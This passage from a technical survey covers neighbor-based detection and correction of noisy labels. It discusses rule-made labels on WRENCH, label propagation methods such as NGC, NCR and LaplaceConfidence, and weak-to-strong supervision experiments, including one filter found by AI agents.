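Better neighborhoods don't guarantee a better classifier. On three-dimensional Tetris shapes with 40% wrong labels, all the labels kept using the rotation-invariant representation were correct, compared with 61% of those kept using ordinary distance. Yet a classifier trained only on the correct labels kept this way reached 75.7% accuracy, while one trained on all the noisy labels reached 88.2%. Keeping only 40% of the examples evidently reduced accuracy more than the wrong labels did.

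### Choosing with a small trusted set

Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared detectors that use a classifier's training history and found none that was best everywhere. They note that tuning a detector is hard because there are normally no true labels to tune it on, and they briefly tried using a small set with both the noisy and the corrected label for each example. Such a set can also help to choose a model, a layer and k:

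1. Draw 400 examples at random from the weakly labeled data. Have a careful person label them without seeing the weak labels, then split them into two halves.
2. List a few candidates, such as three models, three layers of each, and k = 5, 10, 20 and 50.
3. For each combination, score the weak labels in the first half, using neighbors from the whole dataset. The neighbors should keep their weak labels, because the check will have to work with those.
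4. If 40 weak labels in this half are wrong, flag the 40 with the worst scores and count how many flags are right. This fixed number, which Pickler and colleagues also use, prevents a detector from looking better just because it flags more.
5. Choose a combination that does well and whose close variants also do well. Measure its performance on the second half.

The last step matters because the sample is small. If a detector catches 70% of 40 errors, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. If all 36 combinations truly caught 70%, the best could appear to catch about 85% by chance. Similar settings give correlated results, so the actual overestimate would be smaller, but the second half is still needed for an unbiased estimate.

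Trying a few widely spaced values of k is usually enough. On the rotated digits with 60% noise, the share of correct labels kept was 90.5% at k = 20, 94.4% at 160 and 93.9% at 320. With 80% noise, it kept rising, from 37.8% at k = 20 to 48.1% at 320, so larger values are worth adding when noise is heavy, as the theory predicts. On the search snippets, Dang and colleagues found that performance began to decline beyond k = 20.

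Planting errors in the labels can help when trusted labels are scarce. *Class-wise Autoencoders Measure Classification Difficulty And Detect Label Mistakes* (2024) describes flipping labels at random to learn what scores wrong labels get, then using this to turn any score into a probability of error. The same method could rule out poor choices of model, layer and distance before anyone collects trusted labels. But if only the planted errors are counted as wrong, the original errors are treated as correct labels, which distorts the results when few errors are planted. Random flips also can't show how a choice handles mistakes that neighbors share.

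Average agreement needs no trusted labels, but the embedding with the higher average isn't always better at finding errors. Suppose a keyword rule labels 80% of reviews correctly. An embedding that groups reviews perfectly by opinion, with the rule's errors scattered among them, has an average agreement of 0.68, by the earlier formula. An embedding that groups reviews by the rule's keywords has an agreement of 1 but can't find any of the errors. Finetuning on the weak labels can also raise agreement without making errors easier to find. Agreement no better than chance is a good reason to reject a candidate, but when two candidates both pass that test, reading twenty reviews that only one of them flags is a better way to choose than comparing their averages.

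## Tests on labels made by rules

Keyword rules are a harder test than random flips because they, like the kettle rule, can mislabel whole groups of similar texts. People also use such rules to label real training data, so researchers don't have to invent the errors.

### From rules to a classifier

Programmatic weak supervision has three stages. First, a person or a language model (as in *ScriptoriumWS*, 2025) writes labeling functions, which are short programs that either label an example or abstain. One might label a review "favorable" if it contains "good", and another might label it "unfavorable" if it contains "bad". A label model then combines the votes into one weak label per example. Finally, a classifier called the end model trains on the weak labels, usually leaving out examples on which every function abstained.

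The simplest label model is a majority vote. Others estimate how accurate each function is without any true labels. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Shoring Up the Foundations*, describe how the label model FlyingSquid does this for two classes. Count each vote as +1 or −1, and let a be twice a function's accuracy minus 1, so that a perfect function has a = 1 and a coin toss has a = 0. If functions 1 and 2 err independently given the true label, the average product of their votes, m₁₂, equals a₁a₂. With a third function,

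a₁ = √(m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃)

If the three products are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, a₁ is 0.8, so function 1 is right 90% of the time.

*Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025) notes that some label models assume this independence while others allow for dependence. The assumption fails for rules like "broke" and "stopped working" if both mislabel the same reviews about old kettles. The formula then counts their shared errors as evidence of accuracy, much as HOC does when neighbors share errors.

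### Selecting labels on WRENCH

In 2022, Lang and colleagues tested neighbor selection on seven text datasets from *WRENCH* (2021), a benchmark for weak supervision. They combined each dataset with five label models and two end models, BERT and RoBERTa, giving 70 cases. In each case, they ranked the weak labels by the cut statistic and used validation examples with true labels to choose what share to keep. The embeddings came from the pretrained model that they then finetuned as the end model.

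Selection raised the average test accuracy in 61 cases, lowered it in seven and left it unchanged in two. The mean gain was 3.65 percentage points. The table shows accuracy for BERT with majority-vote labels, and the mean gain over all ten combinations of label model and end model.

| Dataset | Labeling functions | BERT, all labels | BERT, selected labels | Mean gain, ten combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
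| IMDb film reviews | 5 | 78.3% | 81.9% | 1.8 |
| Yelp reviews | 8 | 86.9% | 89.5% | 4.5 |
| YouTube spam | 10 | 95.1% | 95.6% | 0.7 |
| TREC questions | 68 | 66.8% | 71.8% | 6.0 |
| SemEval relations | 164 | 85.2% | 92.5% | 8.9 |
| ChemProt relations | 26 | 57.4% | 57.5% | 3.0 |
| AG News topics | 9 | 86.6% | 86.3% | 0.5 |

The largest gain was 19 points, from 72.0% to 91.1% accuracy, for BERT on SemEval with a label model called data programming. But a plain majority vote of the same labeling functions gave 85.2% without any selection, so much of the gain made up for a poor label model. With majority vote, the mean gain over the seven datasets and both end models was 2.8 points.

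Selection can't improve accuracy when the labels have lost nearly all their information. The two unchanged cases both used FlyingSquid on SemEval, where accuracy was 31.8% in every run, with or without selection. The end model probably gave every example the same answer.

The results depended only slightly on having many validation labels. The best fixed share, 60%, gave a median gain of 1.7 points. With only 100 validation examples and majority-vote labels, selection added an average of 2.7 points for BERT and 3.1 for RoBERTa, compared with 2.7 and 2.9 with the full validation sets. Overall accuracy was about a point lower with 100 examples, mostly because they were less reliable for choosing which saved version of the end model to use.

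Lang and colleagues also compared the cut statistic with the label model's own confidence on Yelp reviews, and the cut statistic chose more accurate subsets for all five label models. Many label models give each example a probability for every class, and the entropy of these probabilities measures the model's uncertainty. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely, so the confidence method kept the reviews with the lowest entropy.

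The difference was greatest for majority vote, whose probabilities are a poor guide to accuracy. If a review triggers only one rule, the class that rule picks gets 100% of the votes, so the entropy is 0. If a review triggers six rules and five agree, the winning class gets only 83%, although five matching votes are usually better evidence than one. Neighbors can help with the first review because their labels may come from other rules.

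Selection can also be combined with methods that use the unlabeled text. ASTRA trains a teacher model and a student model in turn, using rule-made labels, a few true labels and a large unlabeled set. Adding the cut statistic improved ASTRA in five of six tests. With ten true labels, accuracy on SemEval rose from 82.7% to 91.1%.

### Fewer labels or cleaner ones

Selection trades coverage, the share of examples that have a weak label, for precision, the share of those labels that are right. The bound by Lang and colleagues that favored filtering under random errors describes this tradeoff for two classes. In full, it also depends on class balance. Let α be the share of "favorable" labels that are wrong, γ the share of "unfavorable" labels that are wrong, n the number of labeled examples, and s the rarer label's share of them. With high probability,

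excess error ≤ C / ((1 − α − γ) × √(n × s))

The error here is the average of the two classes' error rates, and the excess is how far it exceeds the error of the best classifier of the same type. C depends mainly on how complex that type is.

Suppose we keep 60% of the labels without changing the class balance. Having less data multiplies the bound by 1/√0.6, or about 1.29, so selection tightens the bound only if 1 − α − γ grows by more than that factor. If 20% of the labels in each class are wrong, 1 − α − γ starts at 0.6 and has to exceed 0.775, so fewer than about 11% of the kept labels can be wrong. If only 10% are wrong at first, dropping 40% of the labels makes the bound worse even if every remaining label is right.

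Class balance can matter as much as either. If selection reduces the rarer label's share from 50% to 10%, the bound grows by a factor of 2.2. On TREC and SemEval, keeping very few labels gave worse results than keeping them all. Lang and colleagues attribute this to both the smaller training sets and their imbalance.

The proof assumes that the rules and the end model use different views of each example, and that these views are independent given the true label. In the motivating case, the rules use a radiologist's notes and the end model uses only the X-ray. If a rule wrongly assigns a pneumonia label to a note that says "no sign of pneumonia", nothing in the image reflects that mistake, so the wrong labels act like random flips with one rate per class when the end model is trained. The assumption holds only roughly even here, since mild cases may produce both vaguer notes and less distinct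 images.

The proof also assumes that the selection depends only on the notes. In the WRENCH experiments, the rules, the neighbor check and the end model all used the same text, so the bound doesn't strictly apply. The bound explains why selecting an intermediate share often works best, but the evidence that selection helps with keyword rules comes from the experiments.

### Why select before training?

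Training the end model may not make the same corrections as the neighbor check, even though both start from the same embeddings. The ten kettle reviews from the first example suggest why. The keyword rule fits all ten weak labels, but the reviewers' true opinions fit only nine, because the rule mislabeled a favorable review that mentions an old kettle that broke. Training on all ten therefore favors the keywords. If the check removes the mislabeled review, keywords and opinions fit the remaining nine labels equally well, and the end model's pretraining can determine which pattern it learns.

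After selection, every remaining review that contains "broke" is still labeled "unfavorable", so nothing in the training set contradicts the rule. If keywords are easier to learn than opinion, the end model will still learn the keywords.

Memorization may also be part of the explanation. A finetuned BERT can fit individual wrong labels, whereas the check compares each label with 20 others before any training. But selection also helped a linear classifier that had almost no capacity to memorize. Lang and colleagues raised its F1 from 50.7 to 58.0 with majority-vote labels on WRENCH's Census dataset, which uses 13 hand-made features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The check may have added information in this case, because neighborhoods can follow curved class borders that a linear classifier misses. Some of the gain could also come from the change in class mix that a single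 ranking by Z tends to cause.

Another possibility, which Lang and colleagues accept, is that selection merely keeps easy examples. They point out that the rules have already biased the data by labeling only texts that contain certain keywords. Keeping easy examples can also be harmless. In one of their illustrations, the weak labels are mostly wrong near a straight border between two classes and right everywhere else. Selection keeps only points far from the border, all correctly labeled, and a linear classifier can find the border from these points.

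The approach is riskier when the difficult examples follow a different pattern. If favorable reviews of repaired kettles rarely pass the check, the end model may never learn to recognize them. For high-stakes uses, Lang and colleagues recommend testing on trusted labels and checking each subgroup's results separately.

### Extending rules to nearby text

Embeddings can also add labels where the rules abstain. *Train and You'll Miss It* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2020) describes Epoxy, a system that extends each labeling function separately. When a function abstains on an example, Epoxy finds the nearest example on which that function did vote. If the distance is below a set radius, Epoxy copies the vote; otherwise, the function still abstains. The label model then combines the extended votes. For example, a rule that matches "check out my channel" could also label a spam comment that says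 "come see my videos".

The radius controls another tradeoff between precision and coverage. Performance rose as the radius grew, then fell once functions labeled examples too unlike those they had originally labeled. Using one radius for every function, instead of tuning each function's radius on labeled examples, lowered performance by 3.0 points on average.

Liger (Chen et al., 2022) uses the same extension with embeddings from GPT-3 for text and CLIP for video. It also divides the embedding space into clusters and estimates each function's accuracy in each cluster, because a function may be reliable for one kind of text and poor for another. The table gives accuracy for spam and weather and F1 for the other tasks. Epoxy's results use BERT for text and BiT-M, an image model, for video.

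| Task | No extension | Epoxy | Liger, extension only | Liger, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam comments | 83.6 | 89.6 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| Sentiment of weather tweets | 78.0 | 82.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Married couples in news | 47.0 | 48.4 | 50.0 | 52.2 |
| Basketball videos | 27.9 | 42.5 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| TV commercials | 88.4 | 91.8 | 92.3 | 93.5 |
| Tennis rallies | 82.0 | 83.1 | 83.3 | 83.3 |

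Epoxy and the extension-only version of Liger work almost identically, so the difference in their scores probably comes mostly from the embeddings. The difference is very large for basketball, where Epoxy scored only 31.3 with an older image network, ResNet-101. Basketball accounts for about half of Liger's average gain of 14.1 points. The gains on spam and weather are substantial, although the weather set has only 187 training tweets.

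Other measurements also link the gains to the embeddings. Across nine combinations of task and embedding, Chen and colleagues found that Epoxy helped more when the pretrained embeddings were already similar to those of a network finetuned for the task (R² = 0.69). Liger's results also depended on the wording of the input. News sentences that name several people appear once for each pair, with different correct answers. Without a prompt, all copies of a sentence have the same embedding. Adding a question asking whether the pair were spouses raised F1 from 48.5 to 50.2 when it came before the sentence and to 52.2 when it came after.

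Chen and colleagues also proved a limit on how much accuracy an extension can lose. If a function is right on 90% of the examples it labels, and at most 10% of those examples have within the radius an example of another class on which the function abstains, then the copied votes are right at least 80% of the time on average.

But extension copies a single neighbor's vote without checking whether it is right. If a rule has mislabeled a review about an old kettle that broke, Epoxy may give the same label to a nearby favorable review that says "my last one died". Because the two labels now agree, a later neighbor check may count the copied mistake as support for the original.

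### Harder tasks and newer embeddings

The WRENCH results look less impressive compared with training on the trusted labels. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) found in *Weaker Than You Think* that weakly supervised methods rely heavily on clean validation labels, and that training directly on those labels removes most of the methods' advantage, even with five examples per class. This is a problem for Lang and colleagues' main results, which relied on large validation sets.

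*Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of that finding to easy benchmarks. On four of six WRENCH datasets, a classifier trained only on trusted labels needed fewer than 200 of them to match one also trained on the rules' labels. On two harder tasks, sorting bank customers' questions into 77 classes and product reviews into 31, it needed more than 1,000. Rule-made labels are therefore more valuable on these harder tasks, but nobody has yet tested the cut statistic on them.

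The same study improved precision by rewriting the rules. For ChemProt, which concerns relations between chemicals and proteins, the researchers changed some keywords and made seven rules consider the distance between the two names in the text. Precision rose from 55% to 63%, while coverage fell only from 86% to 81%. Matching the F1 of weak supervision then took about 1,600 trusted labels, up from 800. Rewriting a rule can remove a mistake it makes on a whole group of similar texts, which a neighbor check is likely to miss.

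Nobody seems to have repeated the WRENCH selection tests with the embeddings of current language models. The end models in the 2025 benchmark are still BERT and its relatives. Shubham and colleagues returned to the cut statistic in 2026, but mostly with randomly flipped labels, which are much easier to find. On rotated digits with 40% of the labels wrong, 99.7% of the labels the cut statistic kept were correct, even with raw pixels.

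Some related work uses larger or more varied embedding models. *An Approach for Auto Generation of Labeling Functions for Software Engineering Chatbots* (2024) uses a sentence encoder with 11 billion parameters to copy labels to similar questions, but it starts from trusted labels instead of rules. *Embroid* (2023) corrects labels from a language model by using neighbors' votes in several embedding spaces as additional weak sources. A label model then estimates how much to trust each embedding without using true labels. Using several embeddings could reduce dependence on any one of them, but if mistakes cluster together in all of them, neighbors would still agree on the wrong labels.

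## Correcting labels by spreading them over a neighbor graph

Discarding a suspicious label also loses the example, and in some of the earlier tests, losing those examples reduced accuracy more than the wrong labels did. If the neighbors' labels are good enough to cast doubt on a label, they may be good enough to replace it. Label propagation computes all the new values together, so it doesn't have to choose which label to change first. The order would matter if each suspicious example were simply given its neighbors' majority label, because some of those labels may also need replacing, and each replacement changes the next vote.

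### From votes to a graph

Zhu and Ghahramani (2002) proposed the method in *Learning from labeled and unlabeled data with label propagation*, for datasets in which a few examples have trusted labels and the rest have none. Examples labeled "favorable" start at +1, those labeled "unfavorable" at −1, and unlabeled ones at 0. The method repeatedly sets each unlabeled example's value to the average of its neighbors' values, while labeled examples keep theirs. When the values stop changing, the sign of each value gives the example's class.

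This version can't correct a wrong label, because the given labels never change. Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues (2003), in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*, let them change at a price. Let W_ij be the weight of the link between examples i and j, such as their cosine similarity, or 0 if they are not neighbors. Let D_i be the sum of example i's link weights, Y_i its given label and F_i its new value. The new values minimize

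sum over links of W_ij (F_i/√D_i − F_j/√D_j)² + μ × sum over examples of (F_i − Y_i)²

The first part is the smoothness term, which is high when linked examples have different values. The second is the fidelity term, which is high when the new values are far from the given labels, and μ sets its weight. Dividing by √D_i limits the influence of hubs.

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each F_i is zero. If S is the table with entries W_ij / √(D_i D_j), this gives F − SF + μ(F − Y) = 0. Writing α for 1/(1 + μ) turns it into

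F = αSF + (1 − α)Y

Each new value is therefore a mixture of the neighbors' new values, with weight α, and the example's own given label, with weight 1 − α. One way to find F is to start from F = Y, compute the right-hand side, put the result back in, and repeat until nothing changes. (Selective weak-to-strong training smooths its labels with a single step of this kind.) Collecting the terms in F gives the same answer directly:

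F = (1 − α)(I − αS)⁻¹Y

where I is the identity matrix. With more than two classes, Y has one column per class, containing a 1 for the given label and 0 elsewhere, and the largest entry in an example's row of F gives its new label.

### Four linked reviews

Suppose four kettle reviews are each linked to the other three with weight 1. Every D_i is 3, so the entry of S for each pair is 1/3. Three reviews are labeled +1 and one is labeled −1.

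If α = 0.5, then μ = 1. Keeping all four labels gives an objective value of 4, entirely from the smoothness term. Changing the odd label to +1 also gives 4, entirely from the fidelity term. The minimum is about 1.7, reached by a compromise between the two terms. In the first round of the iteration, the odd review's value rises from −1 to 0. After a few more rounds, the other three reviews settle at 0.71 and the odd one settles at −0.14, which is still negative, so it narrowly keeps its label.

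With α = 0.9, the odd review ends at +0.38 and the others at +0.54, so its label changes. This happens once α exceeds 0.6. A plain vote would have changed the label immediately, since all three neighbors disagree with it.

Now suppose all four reviews are truly favorable, but the weak supervisor labeled three of them −1. The numbers are the same with the signs reversed. The one correct label ends at +0.14 when α = 0.5 and at −0.38 when α = 0.9, so the higher α flips it to −1. All four labels then agree, and a later neighbor check would not flag any of them.

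### How far a label spreads

The closed form is also an infinite sum:

F = (1 − α)(Y + αSY + α²S²Y + …)

The first term contains the example's own label, the second its neighbors' labels, the third the labels two links away, and so on. If all examples have the same number of links, a label travels α/(1 − α) links on average, which is 1 at α = 0.5 and 9 at α = 0.9.

Because labels travel this far, propagation can correct some errors that neighbors share. Suppose a group of favorable reviews all have the label −1. A share p of each review's links stays inside the group, and the rest lead to correctly labeled reviews whose values stay close to +1. The group's common value x then satisfies

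x = α(px + 1 − p) − (1 − α)

and is positive when α is greater than 1/(2 − p). A single vote corrects the group only if p is below one half. Propagation can still correct it at p = 0.8 if α is above 0.83. If the group has no links to the outside, no value of α helps.

The same formula applies to a correctly labeled group in unusual surroundings, such as favorable reviews from people who use a leaking kettle as a flowerpot. If 80% of their links stay inside the group and the rest lead to complaints about leaks, spreading keeps their labels at α = 0.5 but overwrites them at α = 0.9. Choosing α means guessing how isolated a group must be before we trust its labels, because the graph alone doesn't show whether the group or its surroundings are right.

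The embedding matters even more here than for flagging, because a useless correction destroys information that the weak labels contained, while a useless flag only wastes someone's time. If the links are unrelated to opinion, a high α pulls every value toward the average of all the labels, and every example ends up with the more common label.

### Graphs inside the training loop

The three methods below adapt propagation to noisy labels. They build their neighborhoods from a network that is learning from those labels, so label errors can affect the neighborhoods used to correct them. Frozen pretrained embeddings avoid this circularity, but the features of a network in training can improve as the labels do.

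*NGC* (Noisy Graph Cleaning; Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2021) combines correction with removal. It rebuilds the graph throughout training and propagates with α = 0.5. At that setting, the odd review in the example would keep its label if propagation started from the given labels, but NGC starts from the network's own averaged predictions for examples it has not marked as clean.

NGC then applies two filters. The confidence filter keeps an example if the propagated value for its given label is higher than an even split among the classes would give, or if some other class has a very high value, in which case the example takes that class as its new label. The connection filter then keeps only the largest connected group of examples in each class. This filter can catch shared errors that a vote would miss. If the favorable reviews that mention something broken link to one another but not to the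 real complaints, they form a separate group under the label "unfavorable", and NGC drops them all. A single link to the main group would let them through, so the confidence filter first removes doubtful examples that might provide one. The connection filter also drops correctly labeled groups that are isolated from the main one.

Wu and colleagues removed one part of NGC at a time. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

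| Errors | Full NGC | No correction | No confidence filter | No connection filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric, 50% | 94.5 | 94.3 | 92.4 | 85.6 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric, 40% | 90.6 | 85.9 | 89.7 | 81.2 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric, 50% | 75.9 | 74.2 | 73.2 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric, 80% | 62.7 | 55.6 | 37.8 | 35.2 |

Correction helped in every row, by 7 points in the last, but the connection filter always mattered more. So most of NGC's advantage seems to come from choosing examples well. On 50 classes of photos from WebVision, a collection with real label errors from web searches, NGC reached 79.2%, compared with 77.8% for the best earlier method.

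Neighbor consistency regularization (NCR) doesn't replace any labels. Iscen, Valmadre and colleagues (2022), in *Learning with Neighbor Consistency for Noisy Labels*, moved the smoothness term into the training loss:

loss = (1 − α) × label loss + α × neighbor loss

The label loss is the usual penalty for contradicting the given label. The neighbor loss measures how far the network's prediction for an example is from the weighted average of its predictions for the nearest neighbors. NCR searches for these neighbors only within the current training batch, so it doesn't need a graph of the whole dataset. It also produces a network that can classify new inputs, while ordinary propagation assigns values only to examples in the graph. On CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, an α of 0.9 worked best.

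The researchers tested NCR on two versions of miniImageNet, one with random label errors and one with photos that an image search had wrongly returned. They also trained a network on the correctly labeled photos alone, which requires knowing which labels are wrong.

| Training method | Random errors, 20% | Search errors, 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.4 | 63.0 |
| Label smoothing | 67.7 | 64.2 |
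| NCR | 67.8 | 64.6 |
| Correct labels only | 70.4 | 64.8 |

NCR clearly beat ordinary training, but label smoothing, which mixes every label with an even spread over all classes and ignores neighbors, did almost as well. Iscen and colleagues point out that NCR would turn into label smoothing if the neighbors were random, so the difference between the two rows roughly measures what the neighbors contributed. That difference is at most 0.4 points here. On the clothing photos in Clothing1M, NCR raised accuracy from 71.7% to 74.4%, but there is no result for label smoothing on that dataset.

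Chen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *LaplaceConfidence*, use propagation to decide how much to trust each label. They propagate the given labels over a graph of the whole dataset and take the resulting value for an example's given class as its confidence w. The example's training target is then

w × given label + (1 − w) × predicted label

where the prediction is an average from two networks trained side by side. In the four-review example with α = 0.5 and one column per class, the odd label would have a confidence of 0.57 and the others 0.86. LaplaceConfidence does not train on the propagated labels themselves, because Chen and colleagues found that this gave worse results. They attribute this to timing, since the networks' predictions are updated at every training step and the propagated labels only once per pass through the data.

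With 90% symmetric noise on CIFAR-100, the method's accuracy peaked at 55.2%, compared with 41.2% for the best earlier method, but averaged only 44.6% over the last ten passes. Much of its performance comes from components other than the graph. When the researchers replaced the graph with an estimate based on each example's training loss, peak accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 96.4% with 20% noise and fell from 94.7% to 93.4% with 90% noise.

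Each propagation is fast, taking about 9 seconds for CIFAR-10's 50,000 photos. On the WebVision photos, keeping only the main directions of variation in the features before building the graph made the computation even faster and raised accuracy from 80.5% to 81.3%. This step might not help with a concept like truth, which contributes little to the variation in a language model's embeddings.

### Replacing or discarding

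Lang and colleagues compared relabeling with discarding in their 2022 work on the cut statistic. On Yelp reviews labeled by rules, they replaced the labels with the worst scores with the majority label among each example's neighbors in frozen BERT embeddings. The training labels became hardly any more accurate, whatever share of them was replaced. Discarding the worst-scoring examples instead did make the remaining labels more accurate. Relabeling also mostly failed to improve the classifiers trained afterward.

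The same scores can be good enough for discarding labels but too poor for replacing them. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 reviews have wrong labels, and a check flags 200 reviews, of which 80 are mislabeled. The check finds twice as many wrong labels as random selection would on average.

- If we keep everything, 80% of the labels are right.
- If we discard the flagged reviews, 120 of the remaining 800 labels are wrong, so 85% are right.
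- If we reverse the flagged labels, we correct 80 errors and create 120, so 76% are right.

Discarding the flagged labels makes the remaining labels more accurate whenever the flagged labels have a higher error rate than the whole dataset. With two classes, replacing the flagged labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. With more classes, an even larger share must be wrong, because the replacement for a wrong label can also be wrong. Relabeling failed on Yelp, which has two classes, so roughly half or more of the labels it changed must have been correct.

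This happens near class borders, for example. In an illustration by Lang and colleagues, most of the weak labels near the border are wrong. Relabeling each doubtful point by its four nearest neighbors makes the labels less accurate overall, because many of those neighbors are also mislabeled, while discarding the doubtful points leaves only correct labels.

Both methods do worse when linked reviews share an error. If three linked reviews have the same wrong label and the fourth is right, discarding the fourth leaves three wrong labels, and replacing its label leaves four. Both results are bad, but discarding the review at least avoids training the strong model on a wrong label for it, and someone can still label it later.

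Relabeling works much better when errors are random. In *KNN-enhanced Deep Learning Against Noisy Labels*, Kong, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a network on noisy CIFAR-10 labels. They then replaced labels by a vote among 100 neighbors in the network's features, retrained the network from scratch, and repeated this for ten rounds. One version let every example vote. The other started with only the 20% of examples in each class with the lowest training loss, which are more likely to have correct labels, and gradually added the rest.

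| Labels right at the start | After votes by all examples | After votes by selected examples |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94.5% | 93.3% |
| 60% | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| 20% | 57.0% | 59.9% |

Even with 80% of the labels wrong, the correct label was still the most common one in each class's neighborhoods, because the errors were spread over nine other classes. Selecting the voters helped when noise was heavy, but the gain was small compared with the gain from voting itself. Kong and colleagues also kept part of the training loss on the original labels. Without this, the network soon settled on the corrected labels, which voting had made easier to learn whether or not they were right.

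Tests on frozen embeddings with realistic label errors are less encouraging. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, relabeling by neighbors in BERT's embeddings increased the errors in one set of labels for news articles and reduced them in another set for the same articles. A good embedding is therefore not enough to justify replacing labels automatically.

But discarding doubtful examples can also hurt training. On miniImageNet with search errors, NCR trained on all the photos beat a network trained only on the correctly labeled ones at every noise level except 40%. The wrongly returned photos often resembled the right ones, so even perfect removal would have lost useful information. Using the propagated values as weights is a reasonable compromise, since doubtful examples stay in training but have less influence.

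### What a few trusted labels change

Such weights can help a lot when trusted labels are scarce. Iscen, Tolias and colleagues (2019), in *Graph convolutional networks for learning with few clean and many noisy labels*, studied 311 ImageNet classes that their feature network had not been trained on. Each class had between 1 and 20 photos with verified labels, plus any photos from a large Flickr collection whose text mentioned the class name. They propagated labels from the verified photos only and used the resulting values to weight the Flickr photos. They represented each class by the weighted average of its embeddings and matched each new photo to the closest averages. The table shows the percentage of new photos whose true class was among the five closest.

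| Verified photos per class | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified photos alone | 45.3 | 57.1 | 69.3 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| Adding Flickr photos, equal weights | 56.1 | 56.4 | 57.1 | 57.7 | 58.7 |
| Adding Flickr photos, propagation weights | 62.6 | 67.0 | 74.6 | 76.3 | 77.7 |
| Adding Flickr photos, graph network weights | 67.8 | 70.9 | 73.9 | 76.1 | 78.2 |

With one verified photo per class, propagation added 17 points. With twenty, it added nothing, but it prevented the large loss that came from weighting all the Flickr photos equally. The method in the last row trains a small neural network to tell verified photos from Flickr ones while mixing information along the graph's links, so Flickr photos closely linked to verified ones still get high weights. This method was clearly better than propagation only when there were one or two verified photos per class.

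Propagation isn't always better than equal weights. On a set of scene photos with one verified example per class, it scored 39.6%, while equal weights scored 44.0%. The graph network also failed on some classes. For "muzzle" (the kind a dog wears), 94% of the Flickr photos were irrelevant, and most showed firearms or animals without a muzzle. The network gave the irrelevant photos an average weight of 0.30 and the relevant ones 0.18.

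Trusted labels can also reverse the result in the four-review example. Suppose the +1 label is known to be right and the other three reviews are labeled −1. If we hold the trusted value at +1, as in Zhu and Ghahramani's method, the others settle at −0.5 when α = 0.5 but at +0.5 when α = 0.9. If those three labels are wrong, α = 0.9 now corrects them, although it previously erased the only correct label. But if the three reviews really are unfavorable and the trusted one is an exception, the same step creates three errors. It is safer to verify a second review from the group before letting one label override the rest.

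A small trusted sample can also show whether to replace or discard flagged labels. Someone could read 50 randomly chosen flagged reviews without seeing either label, then count how often the given label was right and how often the neighbors' majority was. If the neighbors are right 35 times out of 50, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so replacement very probably helps. If they are right only 15 times, replacement would do harm. Discarding could still be worthwhile if fewer than 30% of the labels in the whole dataset are wrong, but estimating that rate takes a second random sample.

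## Tests where a weaker model supervises a stronger one

The most direct test of a neighbor check would flag a small model's labels when they disagree with the labels of nearby examples in the strong model's embedding space, then count how many of the flagged labels are wrong. No published study seems to report that count. Several run similar tests, but they either measure the strong model's accuracy after training or judge labels by something other than the neighbors' labels.

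### Voting in the strong model's activations

EleutherAI ran the closest experiment, using a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to supervise an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 21 language datasets. The team took activations from layer 16 of the pretrained Llama's 32 layers and, for each example, took a vote among the weak labels of its 50 nearest neighbors. One version used the vote itself as the classifier. Another dropped the 10% of training examples whose weak labels disagreed most with the vote, then finetuned Llama on the rest. A third finetuned Llama on the votes instead of the weak labels. All three did poorly compared with ordinary finetuning on the weak labels, although votes sometimes did better on individual datasets.

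One possible cause of the poor results is that the concept can be read from the activations but barely affects the distances between them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the team also got poor results when it repeated all three versions with logistic regression. Filtering with TopoFilter, which works much like NGC's connection filter, didn't help either.

The filters also could have helped only a little. Suppose 800 of 1,000 weak labels are right and a filter drops 100 examples. Accuracy among the rest rises from 80% to 83% if half of the dropped labels are wrong, and to 89% if all of them are. In the tests on rule-made labels, where selection usually helped, the best fixed share to drop was 40%.

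Ordinary finetuning was also a strong competitor. EleutherAI stopped it early, based on held-out weak labels, and added a loss term that rewards confident predictions. Both steps make a student less likely to copy its supervisor's mistakes. The team suggests that this training may already extract nearly everything Llama knows about the tasks. They also relabeled the data with the trained student and trained a fresh copy on the new labels, twice in a row, but the results did not consistently improve, which fits this explanation.

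On most datasets, the neighbor vote became steadily less accurate as k grew beyond 50. More votes would have helped if each neighborhood held a single class and the labeling errors were scattered. So either Llama's larger neighborhoods mix the classes or Qwen's errors cluster in them.

EleutherAI also compared how well the votes and the weak labels rank examples by true class. This comparison shows whether replacing every label would help, but not how many flagged labels are wrong. The team had true labels, weak labels and activations for all 21 datasets, so someone could count these errors from the same data without training another student.

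An experiment by Burns and colleagues suggests why a weak model's errors may be hard to detect from neighbors' labels. They trained strong models, called students, on several sets of artificial labels that had the same error rate as the weak model's labels but put the errors on different examples, such as those where the strong model was least confident. The students' accuracy varied widely. Students often improved throughout training when the errors were random, but students trained on the weak model's own errors often improved at first and then learned the errors. To learn such errors, a student must represent some feature that predicts them, and neighboring examples may share that feature.

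### A filter that kept half the labels

A filter found by AI agents did much better. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine Claude agents look for ways to train Qwen3-4B on labels from Qwen1.5-0.5B. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. One of the agents' methods, called Overlap Density, combines four scores for each example:

- how well a logistic probe, trained on other examples, predicts the weak label from the strong model's frozen embedding
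- the share of nearest neighbors in the same embedding space that have the same weak label
- how close those neighbors are
- how near the weak model's confidence is to a moderate level of about 89%

The method keeps the half of the examples with the highest total scores, balances the classes, and finetunes the strong model on them. Its name comes from Shin and colleagues, but it doesn't look for examples that contain both easy and hard patterns. It reached a performance gap recovered of 0.75, compared with at most 0.23 for four earlier methods that two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning.

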